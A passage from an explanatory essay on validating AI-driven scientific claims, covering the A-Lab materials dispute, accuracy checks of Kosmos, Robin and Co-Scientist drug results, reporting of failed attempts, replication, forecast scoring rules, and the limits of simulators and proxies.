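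They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 successes, and some cases had more than one. In 18 cases they considered the fit so poor that it was meaningless, in 24 there was no evidence for the predicted order, and in three the compound was already on record. They concluded that none of the A-Lab's products was new. Their own fits, which they did not present as final, used data recovered from published graphs.

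Szymanski and colleagues then refitted all the patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of the 40 remaining successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this reanalysis. Szymanski and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The corrected paper counts a target as made if either an ordered or a partly disordered version forms.

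The totals of 36 and zero therefore count different things. The correction supports the claim that the A-Lab can usually make something close to what a database lists, but not the earlier claim that a robot discovered dozens of unknown materials in 17 days. The dispute also shows that before researchers rely on a program that interprets X-ray patterns, they need to test it on samples whose contents they know, including the materials with similar patterns that it is most likely to confuse. Where the patterns are too similar to tell apart, they need another kind of measurement.

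In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) took these problems into account when they tried to make 34 compounds from three databases. They fitted both ordered and disordered models to the data and looked for peaks that only the ordered structure would produce. Six targets formed a structure that at least one database predicted to be stable. Ten formed a disordered version, eleven separated into other substances, and the remaining seven had other or unclear outcomes.

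Only three of the six compounds were clearly new. Two others had appeared in earlier papers, which the researchers found only in a more thorough literature search after the experiments. The sixth had a new composition, but its type of structure was already known for the same three elements. One of the known compounds was in the standard catalogue of crystal structures, but the database the researchers consulted labelled it "theoretical". Experiments can show that a compound exists, but checking that it is new requires a literature search, which can miss earlier reports.

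### Measurements that separate rival explanations

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, works only with existing data. It receives a dataset and a research question, alternates between analysis and reading papers for up to 12 hours, and writes reports. To measure its accuracy, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them without seeing Kosmos's code or sources. The percentages they give correspond to these counts:

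| Type of statement | Checked | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 (85.5%) |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 (57.9%) |
| All | 102 | 81 (79.4%) |

Readers usually want the interpretations, which were the least accurate. With only 19 of them, the true accuracy rate could be from about a third to four fifths. The scientists could mark a result as accurate if their own analysis of the data reproduced it, so the 85.5 percent measures how well Kosmos analyses data, not how many of its findings would hold up in a new experiment.

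One of the reports concerns mice whose brains suffered less damage when researchers activated certain nerve cells and the animals cooled down. From measurements of chemicals in the brains, Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It rejected the rival explanation, that the brains were making more of these building blocks from scratch, because the amounts of raw material and product were not strongly correlated. But the measurements showed only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and an amount can be high because production is fast or because consumption is slow. As Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, only measurements of the chemical flow over time could settle the question, and further analysis of the same dataset would not supply them.

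The original mouse experiment shows how an intervention can distinguish between explanations. Activating the nerve cells might have protected the brain directly, or only by lowering its temperature. Measurements from cooled mice alone could not have shown which, however many were taken, so the experimenters activated the same cells in another group and kept those mice warm. The warm mice were no better off in tests of behaviour, so cooling appears to be necessary for the protection.

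### What have closed-loop systems physically tested?

In a closed-loop system, the results of each experiment help determine the next one. The loop often includes people. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, reads papers, proposes experiments and analyses the results, while human scientists do the laboratory work. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested drugs that might help cells at the back of the eye clear debris. The scientists tested five of its suggestions, gave Robin the data, and then tested ten more.

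The most effective drug was ripasudil, a glaucoma treatment. According to Robin's analysis, it increased the cells' uptake of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same data put the increase at 1.75-fold. Both analyses support the claim that ripasudil has an effect, but their estimates of its size differ greatly. Ghareeb and colleagues note that scientists differ in how they separate the signals of healthy single cells from everything else the instrument records, and that these choices can change the conclusions. The analysis therefore needs checking even when the data come from a physical experiment.

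The experiment also used fluorescent beads in place of real debris. Robin had proposed fragments of light-sensing cells, but the scientists used beads because they were available. The experiment therefore shows that ripasudil makes cultured cells take up more beads. The paper's abstract describes the result as a novel treatment for the disease, and *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) calls it a real, validated discovery. But the experiment included no patients, so it did not test whether ripasudil helps them.

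Google's Co-Scientist, which also generates hypotheses using cooperating agents, raises the same issue. Its developers selected five existing drugs it had suggested as possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia and tested them on cancer cell lines. Their paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), calls these experiments a viability check that cannot replace the usual preclinical and clinical studies. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes a claim that matches the evidence, namely that selected candidates were active against particular leukaemia cells in expert-guided experiments. This claim is stronger than saying the system had an interesting idea, but much weaker than saying it found a treatment.

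Experts chose which of Co-Scientist's suggestions to test, and Robin's developers tested the ones Robin ranked highest. The results therefore can't be used to estimate what share of either system's suggestions is true. For that, the researchers would also have to test some suggestions chosen at random, including ones that look unpromising.

Some claims can be tested without such extrapolation. Fa and Culjak cite a laboratory that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks ran with GPT-5 to make proteins more cheaply and in greater quantity. If the claim is that one mixture produces more protein than another under stated conditions, measuring how much each produces under those conditions tests the claim itself.

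*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that robotic laboratories report attempted trials, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. A robot may complete a thousand trials, spoil two hundred and confirm one claim, so the trial count alone would give some information about the robot but almost none about the science. The paper gives the example of the Mars rover Perseverance, which drove about 90 percent of a 32-kilometre distance using automatic navigation. This is good evidence about navigation but supports no conclusion about Martian rock.

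They also distinguish the conditions a system requested from the conditions it achieved. If a furnace set to 900 degrees reaches only 850, the experiment tested a different claim from the one in the log. A single combined score cannot show whether a bad result came from a poor idea or a faulty furnace.

### A record of every attempt

If 15 useless drugs each have a 5 percent chance of appearing to work, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one will. A report that mentions only that drug looks the same as a report of a drug that really works. Ghareeb and colleagues give the number of candidates they tested, so readers can account for the chance of a false positive.

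The A-Lab's paper sets a good example by listing every target, including the failures, and reporting that only 30 percent of 353 recipes worked even though the laboratory made 63 percent of its targets. In 11 of the 17 failures, the reactions were too slow. The researchers obtained two of these 11 targets after regrinding the powders and heating them to higher temperatures. One was Mg₃NiO₄, the compound without the expected peak. A failed synthesis is thus weak evidence that a compound cannot exist. This also applies to Di Gianluca and colleagues' experiments, in which every sample began with the same melting method.

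Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that missing records undermine claims that language models can reason their way to new science. Companies report successes without saying how many attempts failed. They seldom publish the full conversation, so readers cannot tell how much the scientists contributed. The training data are secret, so nobody can search them for an earlier version of the discovery. Companies also update their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the work. Mossel concludes that such claims do not meet Popper's requirement that a scientific statement be refutable.

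*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (June 2026) calls for public access to the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself, and the full log of prompts and answers that led to the discovery. IBM's Granite models already come with the first three. For most commercial models, the log is the easiest of the four to provide. But the log of a successful attempt doesn't show how many other attempts there were, so developers would also need to publish a list of all attempts, including the failures.

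Mossel's argument concerns how a discovery came about, not whether it is true, since anyone can check a proof without knowing what the model had read. His conclusion is slightly too strong, because people do sometimes refute claims of novelty. For example, Google DeepMind's count of new solutions to Erdős's problems fell from nine to five as people found earlier sources. But keeping the training data secret makes such sources harder to find. If nobody could search the data thoroughly, a claim of originality has not been tested much.

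Mossel also asks what the same researchers would have achieved with the same resources but no AI. Companies can answer this on average by randomly assigning some teams or projects to work without AI. But no record can show this for a single famous discovery.

### Replication by others

Independent repetition can catch mistakes that the original team cannot see. Fa and Culjak cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote in 1935 that no isolated experiment is enough to demonstrate a natural phenomenon, however significant its result.

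Repeating an experiment can reveal problems with the data that repeating the analysis would miss. In the mouse study, Kosmos's estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals agreed almost perfectly with those of the scientists who had collected the data, so a calculation error is unlikely. But both analyses used measurements of the same 17 brains, and if those animals were unusual or the equipment was faulty, both would be wrong.

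A new experiment by another laboratory guards against more of these errors, especially if it uses a different method. For ripasudil, another group could measure whether cells from several donors clear real fragments of light-sensing cells. That test would show if the original effect came from some peculiarity of the beads, which repeating the original procedure would not.

### Forecasts

Forecasting is one of the cleanest external tests for claims about the world, because a forecaster who answers before the result exists cannot have copied it. It requires a question with a definite answer, a closing date, and agreement beforehand about which source will settle the question.

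Forecasts are usually probabilities, so a single outcome seldom shows that a forecast was wrong. The most common way to score forecasts is the *Brier score*. A forecaster who gives an event probability p scores (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it does not, and lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

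This rule rewards honesty. Suppose the forecaster really believes that the probability is q but reports p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what they report, so they do best by reporting p = q, which makes the first term zero. Someone who believes that an event is 70 percent likely expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent, 0.25 for reporting 50 percent, and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent. The benchmarks that encourage models to guess do not make honest reporting the best strategy. The *logarithmic score*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, does, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

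A forecaster can score well without being able to tell which events are more likely. If 5 percent of events happen, a program that always answers 5 percent gets a Brier score of 0.0475, close to the perfect score of 0. A test therefore needs to compare forecasters with a simple rule, or with each other, on the same questions.

Comparing two forecasters' accuracy takes many questions. If their scores differ by 0.02 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, about 400 independent questions are needed for the average difference to reach two standard errors. Questions about the same election or the same stock market provide less evidence, because one surprise affects them all.

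The main drawback of testing forecasts against real events is delay. Nobody can score a forecast about 2036 until 2036, when the model that made it will be long out of use. Developers can ask the model about next week instead, but skill at short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. They can also test a model on events that happened after its training text ends. This gives immediate results, but the test is invalid if later information leaks in, for example through a search engine that returns a recently edited page.

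ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids such leaks by asking only about events that have not yet happened. Expert human forecasters beat the best language model in its first comparison, on 200 questions, but those models are now old and the result can't be applied to current ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* offers a more lasting lesson about correlated errors. The forecasting errors of its three models were so strongly correlated that averaging their forecasts is only about as informative as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. The study could detect this correlation because the events did not depend on the models.

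A good track record shows that a forecaster is reliable on a certain kind of question, but it does not confirm the reasons given for each forecast. For example, a model may correctly predict that a drug trial will fail, based only on the fact that most trials fail, but give a false explanation about the drug's chemistry.

### When do simulators and proxies count?

External tests are often too slow or expensive to use on every candidate. Simulators, and proxies that stand in for the quantity of interest, can screen thousands of candidates so that fewer hopeless ones are tested on patients or animals. For some claims, a simulator is as good as a direct test. A program that simulates a Turing machine carries out the same steps as the machine, so its results are also true of the machine.

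In other cases, a proxy counts as evidence to the extent that someone has compared its results with real outcomes on cases similar to the new ones. The materials databases show why that similarity matters. They list a compound as stable if its calculated energy is no higher than that of any combination of other substances with the same overall composition. Di Gianluca and colleagues review several attempts to make compounds that were calculated to be stable in this way. The table adds their own result and the A-Lab's.

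| Compounds attempted | Made | What counted as made |
|---|---|---|
| 16 from one well-understood chemical family | 15 | Predicted ordered structure, not reported before |
| 15 sulfides and selenides | 0 | Predicted compound |
| 57 A-Lab targets | 36 | Ordered or partly disordered version |
| 16 database targets in another study | 7 | Target compound, though six of the seven were already known |
| 34 by Di Gianluca and colleagues | 3 | Predicted ordered structure, not reported before |

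Similar proxies were right 15 times out of 16 in one family of compounds and 0 times out of 15 in another group. The success rate from the first would have been useless for predicting the second. The different definitions explain some of the variation, but not this contrast.

The databases' predictions also conflict. One database predicts that Ti₂Pt₈Ge is stable by a comfortable margin, and another that it is unstable by more than twice that margin; the compound did not form. Among the A-Lab's targets, all of which were calculated to be stable or nearly so, the calculated energy had no clear relationship with whether synthesis succeeded.

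A second proxy can sometimes correct for the first one's errors. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a model that estimates from the chemical formula alone how likely a compound is to be disordered. At least 14 of their 34 targets had estimates above 50 percent, and none of these formed a predicted ordered structure. The six targets that did form one all had estimates of 20 percent or less. Discarding every target above 50 percent would have raised the share that formed a predicted structure from 18 percent to at least 30 percent. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results makes the rule look better than it is, so a fair test would need new compounds. The researchers had used the model beforehand to choose eight of the targets. None of the eight came out mainly disordered, although three separated into other substances.

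Even a well-calibrated proxy needs fresh checks when a system optimises against it, because the search favours candidates that the proxy wrongly scores highly. One practical approach is to screen candidates with the proxy, run the real test on a sample of both accepted and rejected ones, and use the results to update the proxy's estimated error rates. Testing only accepted candidates would not show how many good ones the proxy rejects.

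### Claims that remain hard to test

Real experiments cannot keep pace with agents that generate claims around the clock. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of coding agents to make progress in several fields and gave them no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas. The two researchers estimate that reviewing this output would take them months, and they found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. In a sixth area, the work stopped at proposals for laboratory experiments. A proof checker can process the proofs without waiting for anyone, but testing a claim with a chemical reaction or a clinical trial means waiting for it to finish.

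Other claims may never be testable, however long we wait. If two people had a conversation in 1850 and neither wrote it down, there may never be a way to establish what they said. New evidence about the past sometimes turns up in archives or in the ground, so a historical claim can be tested if it implies that a particular document should exist. When the evidence is gone, a filter can only compare the claim with what survives.

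Counterfactual claims are similarly hard to test. A trial can show that a drug lowers the death rate, because it compares two groups, but nobody can observe whether a particular patient who took the drug would have died without it. Nor can anyone observe what would have happened if a government had chosen another policy, although comparisons between similar countries can make some answers more plausible.

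Rare outcomes can be tested in principle, but doing so takes a very large number of trials. If something goes wrong with probability r in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)^n, which equals 5 percent when r is roughly 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be about 1 percent, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. For disasters that might happen once a century, nobody can run the trials, so the estimate has to come from a model built from more common events.

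Measurement can't settle value judgements. An experiment can measure how many deaths a speed limit prevents and how much time it adds to drivers' trips, but not whether preventing those deaths is worth the extra time. A filter can check the factual claims in such an argument and leave the judgement to the people affected.
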